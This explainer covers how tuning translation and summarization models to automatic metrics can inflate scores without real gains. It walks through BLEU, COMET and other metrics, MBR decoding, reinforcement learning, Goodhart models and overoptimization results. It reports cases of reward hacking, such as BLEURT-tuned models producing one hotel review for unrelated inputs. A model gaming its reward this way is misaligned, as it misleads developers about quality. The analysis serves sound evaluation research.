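# How to tell real improvement from metric exploitation when evaluation metrics disagree

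## The three kinds of metric and how a model is tuned to one

Automatic evaluation metrics are programs that score machine-written text. Researchers in machine translation and summarization use them because human judgment is slow and expensive, and a team may want to compare dozens of versions of a model in a week. The older metrics count how many words an output shares with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same input. Many newer ones are neural networks trained on human ratings to predict how people would rate a new output. Developers also use metrics to build models. A metric can select the training data, pick one of several candidate outputs, or supply the reward that a model is trained to increase. These uses raise the score on that metric, but the text may not be better, and it is harder to tell whether it is when a second metric goes down.

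Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) report such a case for English-to-Chinese translation in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. They generated 20 candidate translations of each passage with Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialized in translation, and used a neural metric called COMET to choose among them. Compared with the model's ordinary output, the average COMET score rose from 87.22 to 88.38, while BLEU, an older metric that matches words against a reference, fell from 44.46 to 40.21. Higher is better on both. Of the other metrics in the comparison, some rose and others fell.

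Pombal and colleagues cite a published conversion by which a COMET gain of more than one point would mean that humans prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90 percent of the time. They think that figure is probably too high here, because the translations were chosen using COMET. A four-point drop in BLEU, taken alone, would suggest that the translations got worse. The new translations may be better and simply use different words from the reference. Or COMET may miss some kinds of error, so that choosing by COMET score favors translations that contain them. Both explanations fit the two averages, so we first need to look at what each metric measures.

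### How the metrics compute their scores

A lexical metric scores an output by the words or characters it shares with a reference text. BLEU, which dates from 2002, is the best known. It works with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision $p_n$ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Repetition does not help: if the reference contains "the" twice, a third "the" in the output earns no credit. Lee, Kim and Yoo (2026), in *An Explainable Approach to Document-level Translation Evaluation with Topic Modeling*, give the formula, which with the usual equal weights reads

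$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |h| > |r| \\ e^{\,1-|r|/|h|} & \text{if } |h| \le |r| \end{cases}$$

where $|h|$ is the length of the output and $|r|$ that of the reference. The exponential part is the geometric mean of the four precisions. BP is the brevity penalty, without which a very short output made of safe words could score well. For an eight-word output against a ten-word reference it comes to about 0.78. Evaluators normally pool the counts over a whole test set and report the result on a scale from 0 to 100.

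chrF applies the same idea to characters and takes recall into account as well as precision. With $P$ for the share of the output's character n-grams that occur in the reference, and $R$ for the share of the reference's character n-grams that occur in the output, the score is an F-score, a weighted average of the two:

$$\text{chrF} = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{P \cdot R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Language Weaver's *chrF (character n-gram F-score)* gives the standard settings as n-grams of up to six characters and $\beta = 2$, which weights recall more than precision. Because chrF matches characters, "postpone" earns partial credit against "postponed", while BLEU gives none. chrF also runs from 0 to 100.

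Summarization has its own family of lexical metrics, ROUGE. ROUGE-N was originally a recall measure, the share of the reference summary's n-grams that appear in the output. Many papers now report an F-score version. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Both range from 0 to 1, or 0 to 100 after rescaling, and higher is better.

A short sentence shows what this kind of counting leaves out. Take the German "Die Sitzung wurde auf Montag verschoben", with the reference translation "The meeting was postponed until Monday". A word-for-word translator might render "auf" as "on" and write "The meeting was postponed on Monday", which is wrong: now Monday is the day of the postponement. A freer translator might write "They pushed the meeting back to Monday", which is right. The matches with the reference, ignoring capital letters, are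 these:

| Translation | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting was postponed on Monday | 5/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 1/3 | 53.7 |
| They pushed the meeting back to Monday | 3/7 | 1/6 | 0/5 | 0/4 | 0 |

The wrong translation scores 53.7 and the right one scores zero, because a geometric mean with a zero in it is zero. Software for scoring single sentences usually smooths the zeros into small positive numbers, but the wrong translation still scores higher. Such errors partly average out over thousands of sentences, unless tuning makes a model's wording freer overall.

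Reference-based neural metrics are designed to measure more than whether a translation's wording matches the reference. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) starts from XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on text in many languages. The network converts the source, the output and the reference separately into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of each text. It then computes the element-by-element products and absolute differences between the output's embedding and each of the other two. A small regression network takes these, together with the embeddings of the output and the reference, and produces a single score. Training minimizes the squared error between that score and a human rating of the same translation. A COMET score is therefore a prediction of a human rating, and its accuracy is limited by the ratings and the kinds of translation in the training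 data.

BLEURT is a closely related metric. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a regression model, built on the language model BERT, that takes the output and the reference as inputs but not the source. Its developers trained it on human ratings and a large amount of artificially generated data. Its scores mostly fall between 0 and 1, and higher is better.

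Google's MetricX, by contrast, predicts an error score, so lower is better, and a reader who skims a results table can easily mistake an improvement for a loss. The version in *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) can score a translation against the source, the reference or both. Its training data includes synthetic examples of known failures, such as a fluent sentence unrelated to the source. Early versions had a fixed range from 0 to 25. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) dropped the upper limit because test passages had grown to several paragraphs and their human error scores could exceed 25.

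A reference-free metric scores an output from the source text alone, a task called quality estimation. The standard example is COMETKiwi (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, *CometKiwi*, 2022), which encodes the source and translation together as one sequence, whereas COMET encodes each text separately. An early training phase used references, on 657,000 rated translations, but the next phase left them out, and the finished metric needs none. It is convenient for tuning because it can score translations of text that no human has translated. MetricX also has a reference-free mode, MetricX-QE. XCOMET, a relative of COMET that also marks the errors it detects, works with or without a reference.

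The neural metrics were adopted because they agree with human judgments more often. In *COMET-22*, Rei, de Souza and colleagues (2022) trained an updated COMET on human ratings from 2017 to 2020 and tested it on news translations from 2021 that professionals had checked for errors. They measured how often each metric ranked a pair of translation systems in the same order as the human scores did. Averaged over three language pairs, BLEU ranked 53 percent of the pairs correctly and chrF 55 percent, where chance would give 50. BLEURT reached 68 percent, COMET 74 and COMETKiwi 75. These results are a good reason to trust COMET over BLEU when neither metric was used to train the systems or choose their outputs, but a much weaker one when COMET has chosen one system's outputs, because the test did not isolate that situation.

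The metrics also use different scales. Unbabel, COMET's developer, designed the newer model to output scores between 0 and 1, which many papers multiply by 100, but bad translations still score well above 0. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored a real English to Chinese system at 0.862 and a file of empty lines at 0.392. When they replaced a system's Russian translations with Ukrainian ones, the score fell only from 0.853 to 0.797. A lexical metric would score the empty lines 0. With ranges this different, it makes no sense to subtract the 4.25 points that BLEU lost in the opening case from the 1.16 that COMET gained and call the result a net decline.

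| Kind | Metric | Inputs besides the output | Usual scale | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | BLEU, chrF, ROUGE | reference | 0 to 100 | higher |
| Reference-based neural | BLEURT | reference | roughly 0 to 1 | higher |
| Reference-based neural | COMET | source and reference | 0 to 1, often times 100 | higher |
| Reference-based neural | MetricX | reference, in recent versions also the source | 0 to 25, no upper limit since 2025 | lower |
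| Reference-free | COMETKiwi | source | 0 to 1, often times 100 | higher |
| Reference-free | MetricX-QE | source | as MetricX | lower |

An LLM judge is a large language model that rates a text, or lists its errors, according to written instructions, with or without a reference. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) prompts the model to list major and minor errors, as professional annotators do. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds worked examples in several languages to a similar prompt. A model can be tuned to a judge just as it can to any other metric. When Pombal and colleagues used the judge Prometheus 2 to choose Chinese-to-English translations, the judge's average score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99.

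### How a metric gets into a model

The mildest way to tune a model to a metric is data filtering, which affects the model's translations only indirectly, through its training data. A developer scores a large pool of example translations, usually with a reference-free metric, and trains the model on the highest-scoring ones. Pombal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by score. With COMETKiwi as the filter, the English-to-Chinese model scored 72.99 on COMETKiwi, against 67.79 with random selection. BLEU also rose, from 21.70 to 26.16, so tuning to a neural metric does not necessarily lower lexical scores.

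Reranking uses a metric to choose among a model's outputs without changing the model's weights. The model generates several candidates, a reference-free metric scores each one, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

A reference-based metric cannot do this directly, because nobody has a reference for a new text. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, or MBR decoding, gets around the problem by letting the candidates serve as references for each other. From a set $H$ of sampled candidates it returns

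$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h \in H} \; \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{h' \in H} u(h, h')$$

where $u(h,h')$ is the metric's score for candidate $h$ with candidate $h'$ in the role of the reference. (COMET also takes the source as an input at this point.) The winner is the candidate that the metric rates most similar to the rest, and with 20 candidates that takes up to 400 scorings per passage. The name comes from decision theory: if the sample represents the translations the model thinks plausible, this choice has the lowest expected loss. The COMET gain in the opening case came from MBR decoding. The baseline there was greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most probable next token at every step and no metric is involved.

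Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the weights. The model writes an output, the metric's score for it serves as the reward $r$, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The usual objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big( \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\, r(x,y) \; - \; \lambda \, \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot|x)\big) \Big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy from before training, and $x$ is an input. The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the copy, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. A large $\lambda$ keeps the model's output close to what it wrote before training, while a $\lambda$ near zero leaves the metric as the only constraint.

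Minimum risk training is an older relative. Yan and colleagues first trained translation models in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned them to minimize

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{\hat{y} \in \mathcal{Y}(x)} P(\hat{y}\,|\,x;\theta)\, \Delta(\hat{y}, y)$$

where $y$ is the reference and $\Delta$ is a loss that shrinks as the metric's score grows. The inner sum should cover every possible translation, which is out of the question, so they approximated it with 12 candidates per source sentence. Minimizing this risk amounts to maximizing the expected metric score. The formula has no KL penalty, so nothing in it ties the model to its earlier behavior.

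Preference optimization replaces the running score with pairs. A developer samples several outputs for each input, lets the metric pick a better one $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$, and trains the model to widen the gap in probability between them. In direct preference optimization, a common version, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\left( \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)} \right)$$

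with $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The frozen copy $\pi_0$ does the work of the KL penalty. The metric appears nowhere in the loss, yet every pair carries its ranking, so a team that downloads a ready-made preference dataset may tune to a metric without knowing it.

The optimized metric is the one used for training, selection or filtering, and a held-out metric is one used for none of these. Pombal and colleagues call it metric interference when the same metric, or a related one, is used for both tuning and evaluation. They found stronger effects for MBR decoding than for data filtering, which makes sense because MBR applies the metric much more directly to the final text.

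### Real improvement and exploitation

A real improvement is a gain that human judges confirm under a stated protocol. Exploitation, also called reward hacking, is a gain on the optimized metric while quality, as judged by careful humans, stays the same or falls. Neither definition involves a second metric, so a fall in BLEU is only evidence, possibly weak, for one or the other.

Optimizing for a metric sometimes improves the text and sometimes only exploits the metric. Pombal and colleagues cite several studies in which human judges preferred translations from metric-guided decoding, including MBR, to greedy ones. But Yan and colleagues tuned an English-to-German model to BLEURT until it produced much the same hotel review for many unrelated source sentences, and these outputs all got high BLEURT scores. In many cases, the text probably does improve, but by less than the optimized metric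 indicates.

The definitions rest on human judges, so the protocol the judges follow matters. The most thorough one in common use is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in the form described in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021). Professional translators read the whole document and highlight every error, up to five per passage, labeling each by category (accuracy, fluency, terminology and so on) and severity. A major error adds 5 points, a minor one 1, and a minor punctuation error 0.1, while a passage too garbled to analyze gets 25. Scores therefore run from 0 for a perfect translation to 25 for the worst. The choice of protocol can overturn a ranking. When Freitag and colleagues used MQM to re-annotate English to German translations from WMT, the annual machine translation conference, one human translation rose from last of ten in the original evaluation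 to third, behind only the two other human translations.

MQM needs trained experts, who are expensive and, for some languages, unavailable. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a lighter protocol, ESA. Annotators mark major and minor errors without sorting them into categories, then score the passage from 0 to 100, higher being better, with their own markings in view. On 13 sets of English to German translations, ESA ordered 94.9 percent of the system pairs the same way as an earlier, high-quality MQM campaign. A new round of MQM with different annotators matched the earlier campaign equally often, but those annotators marked only 0.53 errors per passage, compared with 3.37 in the earlier campaign. Both groups were professionals following the same protocol on the same translations, so a human score for a tuned model means little unless the same annotators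 also judged the untuned one.

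## Why tuning to one metric pulls the others apart

Goodhart's law is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, trace that sentence to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern and the idea to the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone uses them for control. The law explains why a COMET score is weaker evidence of quality once COMET has been used to choose the translations, but not how much weaker, or what should happen to the BLEU score. We can work out both with a small statistical model, at least for mild tuning.

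### A model of selection

Let $Q$ be the quality of an output as careful human judges would rate it, and let the optimized metric be $M = Q + S$. The error $S$ is anything that raises the score without improving the text, such as too much credit for smooth, free wording. Suppose $Q$ and $S$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Then $M$ has variance 2 and a correlation of 0.71 with quality, which would be respectable for a metric.

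Now keep only the outputs that score $m$, and let $X$ be any other quantity with mean 0, such as quality itself or the score on a second metric. Split $X$ into a part proportional to $M$ and a remainder:

$$X = bM + e, \qquad b = \frac{\text{cov}(X,M)}{\text{var}(M)}$$

With this choice of $b$ the remainder has no covariance with $M$, because $\text{cov}(e,M) = \text{cov}(X,M) - b\,\text{var}(M) = 0$. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence. Fixing $M$ at $m$ therefore leaves the average of $e$ at zero, and

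$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid M = m] = \frac{\text{cov}(X,M)}{\text{var}(M)} \cdot m$$

For other distributions this is only the best straight-line approximation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the version for $X = Q$ in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They call the effect regressional Goodhart. Selecting for a high score always selects partly for error, so quality rises less than the score does.

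Outputs two standard deviations above average on $M$ have $m = 2.83$. (This is slightly stronger selection than picking the best of 20 random draws, which is on average 1.87 standard deviations up.) The covariance of $Q$ with $M$ is 1, half the variance of $M$, so quality rises by half of 2.83, or 1.41, and the other half of the metric's gain is error.

Suppose a held-out metric $Q + T$ has an error $T$ with variance 1 that is independent of both $Q$ and $S$. This metric also rises 1.41 on average, which matches the real gain in quality. But if $T$ has a correlation of 0.6 with $S$, the held-out metric's covariance with $Q + S$ is 1.6, and it rises 2.26, which overstates the gain by 60 percent.

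A lexical metric might behave like $L = Q - 1.5S$. If $S$ is excess credit for free wording, word matching penalizes that wording. The covariance of $L$ with $M$ is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, so $L$ falls by 0.71 even though the outputs got better.

| Quantity | Formula | Change when selecting on $M$ | Change if only $S$ rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | $Q$ | +1.41 | 0 |
| Optimized metric | $Q + S$ | +2.83 | +2.83 |
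| Held-out metric, independent error | $Q + T$ | +1.41 | 0 |
| Held-out metric, error correlated 0.6 with $S$ | $Q + T$ | +2.26 | +1.70 |
| Lexical metric | $Q - 1.5S$ | −0.71 | −4.24 |

The last column is pure exploitation, where tuning raised $S$ by 2.83 and left quality unchanged. If the held-out metric shares errors with the optimized one, a developer who looks only at the direction of the changes would see both neural metrics rise and the lexical metric fall in both columns. So two metrics can agree when quality has not improved, and a real improvement can still make metrics disagree. The developer can tell the two cases apart only with a metric whose errors are independent of the optimized metric's. Such a metric may be hard to find, since neural metrics trained on similar human ratings may well share errors. The lexical score falls six times as far under exploitation, but that helps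 only someone who already knows the coefficient of −1.5.

$L$ and $M$ can move in opposite directions even though both are decent metrics. Across all outputs, $L$ correlates 0.55 with quality and $M$ correlates 0.71, yet their correlation with each other is −0.20. This is because their errors are negatively correlated, strongly enough to outweigh the positive correlation that comes from both tracking quality.

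Selection also makes the optimized metric less informative about the quality of the remaining outputs. Among the top 2.3 percent of outputs, those scoring above 2.83, the correlation between $M$ and quality drops from 0.71 to 0.32. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, prove that under normal distributions this correlation goes to zero as the threshold rises, while average quality keeps rising. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

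### What the model cannot produce

In this model tuning is never harmful, only less useful than the score suggests. Letting quality and error correlate does not change that. If $Q$ has variance $a$, $S$ has variance $b$ and their covariance is $c$, quality rises by

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}$$

for each unit of $M$, which is also the coefficient that Majka and El-Mhamdi derive for strong selection. The denominator is the variance of $M$ and the numerator is the covariance of $M$ with quality. Quality can fall only if the metric already ran against quality before any tuning, and nobody would choose such a metric.

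In practice, optimization sometimes makes outputs worse, and the best-known measurements of this are by Gao and colleagues. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses to ordinary instructions. They trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and then optimized a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by reranking $n$ candidates (best-of-n sampling).

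They measured the amount of optimization by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the tuned model and the original. For best-of-n this divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so 20 candidates give $d = 1.43$. The proxy score kept rising with $d$. The gold score rose at first and then fell, and two formulas fitted it well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-n}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

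$R$ is the gain in gold score over the original model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. At small distances $\alpha$ dominates and the gain grows. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best-of-n gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and it falls back to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

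Larger proxies and more training data raised gold scores and reduced their decline. A KL penalty, the usual safeguard in reinforcement learning, only had the same effect as stopping early. At a given KL distance from the original model, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. KL distances were also not comparable between methods, since reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-n reranking did. A developer therefore cannot apply a safe distance found for reranking to reinforcement learning.

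A weakness of this experiment is that the gold judge was itself a neural network, and Gao and colleagues warn that reward models' errors may correlate substantially. In the model above, gold and proxy might share part of $S$, and the gold score would then understate the exploitation.

### Very large errors

What the linear model lacks is a small number of outputs on which the metric is badly wrong. Suppose that one output in 1,000 is junk of quality −3 to which the metric gives a score of 10, and that the other 999 behave as before. Across all outputs the metric still correlates 0.67 with quality, compared with 0.71 without the junk, so an ordinary test of the metric would hardly notice. Best-of-n sampling then gives these averages:

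| Candidates | Metric score of the winner | Quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.79 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 4.16 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 8.01 | −1.05 |
| 10,000 | 10.00 | −3.00 |

The chance that at least one candidate is junk is 2 percent with 20 candidates and 63 percent with 1,000. When junk is present, it gets the highest score. As the number of candidates grows, the score keeps rising, but quality peaks at about 60.

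In general, the effect of selecting for high scores depends on how fast large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings average quality back to where it started. The score is the sum of quality and error, so when only error is at all likely to be extremely large, an extremely high score is almost certainly due to error. If the error is independent and light-tailed, average quality keeps rising, as it does in the linear model.

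They also show that a KL penalty gives no protection when the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose a model produces outputs scoring around $t$ with probability $c/t$. This adds about $c$ to its average score, however large $t$ is. Under a heavy tail, such outputs are common enough to begin with that the KL cost of producing them this often approaches zero as $t$ grows. The model can therefore get a high average score while behaving almost exactly as before, apart from an occasional absurd output.

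This trick needs a metric with no upper limit, and COMET's scores are meant to stay between 0 and 1. But a limited range by itself doesn't prevent collapse. In the table above, no score meaningfully exceeds 10, and quality still collapses because the junk candidates only have to outscore the good ones.

Heavy tails probably don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues found, though. Kwa and colleagues had a chat model write 16,000 short texts and scored them with Starling 7B, an open reward model. The scores looked approximately normal. A deliberate search for high-scoring nonsense found text with a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model would practically never write it. Their preferred explanation for the decline is that the metric's error depends on the output's quality. For example, a metric might make no errors on very good or very bad outputs and large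 random errors, in both directions, on mediocre ones. This metric is unbiased at every level of quality, but the highest scores still go to mediocre outputs because only those get large positive errors.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization moves the outputs away from the kind the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may score length highly even where extra length no longer helps. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. The two explanations of the decline are compatible, since we would expect both large proxy errors and poor quality in outputs unlike the training data.

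### What later work has found

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when best-of-n turns harmful for questions with right and wrong answers. Let the scores of right answers be normal with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers normal with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, sampling helps at first and then hurts. The top wrong answer catches up with the top right answer at roughly

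$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

The formula is extremely sensitive to the spread. With means one unit apart and $\sigma_c = 1$, it gives about 23 candidates if $\sigma_w$ is 1.4 and about 270,000 if $\sigma_w$ is 1.2. The formula is an approximation, and accuracy may not peak at exactly the number it gives, but it shows that two metrics with the same average accuracy can be tuned by very different amounts before accuracy starts to fall.

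The errors that matter are those among the highest-scoring outputs. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1 percent of scores about half the time. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated that when a proxy misorders only the best outputs, results look acceptable close to the original model but collapse further away. A proxy that ranks just the top 10 percent correctly and misjudges the rest comes close to the best possible result at moderate distances. Most tests of translation metrics average over good and bad systems, so they provide little information about errors among the best outputs.

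*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of responses were worse than average. In only one of the six did quality clearly rise and then fall as the number of candidates grew, and it peaked at two candidates. In three others, any selection lowered quality. These results are reassuring for reranking a few dozen candidates, but they are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, which can change a model much more. The tasks also had definite right answers, unlike translation.

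Tuning to a proxy can also produce patterns other than the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to true quality plus a constant is harmless, even though every score is wrong, because it still ranks outputs correctly. At the other extreme, tuning may never improve true quality. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model for legal reasoning on a proxy that scored surface features of its answers. The proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, so there was no peak at which to stop.

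Preference optimization has no separate reward model to measure, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these judgments well, but a quadratic in $d$, essentially their formula for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. I think the data therefore support a rise and then a fall in the score much more strongly than they support the exact equation.

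More human ratings make a proxy harder to exploit, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, $C$, and derived that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log C,\, K\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log C$, further tuning has nothing reliable left to work with. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on $C$ explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in peak gain, and about 95 to 96 percent when the labels were noisy. A plain logarithm did nearly as well for the smallest proxy. Either way the curve is very flat: 500 times as many comparisons raise $\sqrt{\log C}$ by only 40 percent. If translation metrics behave similarly, and nobody in these experiments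 tested one, a developer cannot expect a somewhat larger set of human ratings to make COMET safe to optimize without limit.

### Three causes of disagreement

The single number $Q$ hides one reason why metrics disagree. A translation can be accurate, meaning that it preserves the meaning of the source, and fluent, meaning that it reads naturally, and metrics weight these qualities differently. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025) proves that accuracy and fluency trade off, and demonstrates this on systems submitted to WMT in 2024. The tradeoff would explain why tuning to an accuracy metric such as BLEU at first makes translations more fluent and later, when the system overfits the metric, makes them much less fluent. According to *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025), most popular translation metrics favor accuracy, as do the WMT tests that researchers use to evaluate the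 metrics. When a metric that favors accuracy rises and one that favors fluency falls, the translations may have become both more accurate and less fluent.

Corpus averages can hide this conflict. *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (2024) found that accuracy and fluency correlate positively across a whole corpus but negatively among different translations of the same passage. The positive correlation presumably arises because some passages are easier to translate both accurately and fluently. Reranking and MBR decoding choose among translations of one passage, where the two qualities conflict. Two metrics that agree well across a test set can therefore disagree when a developer uses one of them to choose outputs.

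A narrow or poor reference is another cause. In the earlier example, BLEU gave zero to "They pushed the meeting back to Monday" because the only reference was "The meeting was postponed until Monday". If we add a second reference, "They moved the meeting back to Monday", and count a run of words as a match when it appears in either, the correct translation scores 64.3. The wrong one, "The meeting was postponed on Monday", stays at 53.7, so the ranking reverses even though the metric and the translations are the same. *BLEUBERI* (2025) similarly found, on a larger scale, that BLEU agreed better with human preferences as the number of references grew, especially when stronger language models wrote them. That experiment used answers to instructions, where acceptable wordings probably vary even more than in translation.

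The remaining cause is an exploitable error in the optimized metric, the junk in the example above. One case is the hotel review that Yan and colleagues got by tuning to BLEURT, a "universal" translation that scores highly against any reference. They also found such translations for BARTScore, another neural metric. They trace the defect partly to biases in the metrics' training data and partly to how the metrics model the task. Extra references would not remove this kind of disagreement, because the high score does not depend on the reference.

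These causes can affect the same model at once. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021), tuning to BLEURT lowered BLEU on all three of the larger datasets. The researchers then read translations on which BLEURT had risen by at least 0.3 and BLEU had dropped by at least 3 percent. Some had better word order or covered more of the source, so the lower BLEU was misleading. They also found translations that were nearly equal in quality to the baseline's but had very different BLEURT scores, apparently because of rare words such as names.

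## Finding out which metrics the tuning has touched

A metric can confirm an improvement only if its errors are independent of those of the metrics used in tuning. Anyone judging a tuned model should therefore make two lists before looking at any scores. The first should include every point at which a metric influenced the model, and the second should include every evaluation metric that shares training data, a base model or a developer with one of those metrics.

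Some of the metrics that tuning has touched are obvious, such as the metric used in MBR decoding, but others are easy to overlook. *Mending the Holes* (2026) describes a translation reward that combines quality estimation with measures of language and word alignment to limit reward hacking, and all three parts count as optimized metrics. A team that keeps the checkpoint with the highest COMET score on a validation set has also selected for COMET, if only mildly.

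Metrics may also have influenced the base model's training. Pombal and colleagues cite Tower-v2, the model in the opening case, as a system whose developers used metrics to filter training data. Its greedy translations involved no metric at decoding time, but a metric had already influenced the weights. This doesn't undermine a comparison between greedy and MBR output from the same weights, but it matters when someone compares Tower-v2 with a model trained on unfiltered data.

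### Direct and indirect interference

Pombal and colleagues write an ordinary evaluation as

$$\hat{q} = \mathcal{M}(x, h(x), r)$$

where $x$ is the source, $h(x)$ the model's output, $r$ the reference and $\mathcal{M}$ the metric. Metric interference occurs when a metric $\mathcal{M}'$ has influenced the output:

$$\hat{q} = \mathcal{M}(x, h(x; \mathcal{M}'), r)$$

$\mathcal{M}'$ may be $\mathcal{M}$ itself, or another metric that correlates with it for reasons other than quality. So the definition covers a team that tunes with COMETKiwi and evaluates with COMET.

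Interference is direct when the metric is used to choose among finished outputs, as in reranking and MBR decoding. It is indirect when the metric influences the model's weights $\theta$, which gives $\hat{q} = \mathcal{M}(x, h(x; \theta(\mathcal{M})), r)$. Data filtering, preference optimization and reinforcement learning are all indirect. Pombal and colleagues expect direct interference to distort evaluation more. That fits their comparison of MBR decoding with data filtering, but it is doubtful as a general rule, since reinforcement learning can change a model's outputs much more than reranking does.

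### What filtering does to the other metrics

The data-filtering experiment compared four training sets of 80,000 examples from the pool of 10 million: a random one, and those with the highest scores on COMETKiwi, on reference-free XCOMET and on MetricX-QE. These are the English-to-Chinese results:

| Filter | BLEU | chrF | COMET | COMETKiwi | BLEURT | XCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
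| Random | 21.70 | 24.36 | 76.78 | 67.79 | 59.71 | 70.19 | 3.78 |
| COMETKiwi | 26.16 | 26.57 | 79.28 | 72.99 | 62.73 | 74.35 | 2.86 |
| XCOMET | 24.16 | 26.13 | 77.51 | 68.54 | 59.05 | 75.27 | 2.97 |
| MetricX | 23.07 | 24.04 | 78.74 | 72.08 | 61.87 | 74.85 | 2.66 |

Each filter led to the best score on its own metric. The advantage extended to closely related metrics, since COMET was highest under the COMETKiwi filter even though COMET was not used as a filter. Yet across all the filters, scores improved over random selection in 25 of 27 comparisons, counting the reference-free versions of XCOMET and MetricX. The exceptions were small losses in BLEURT under the XCOMET filter and in chrF under the MetricX filter.

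BLEU and chrF are not trained on human ratings, so their gains are decent evidence that filtering helped. It is harder to tell which filter was best, because the ranking depends on which neural metric is used.

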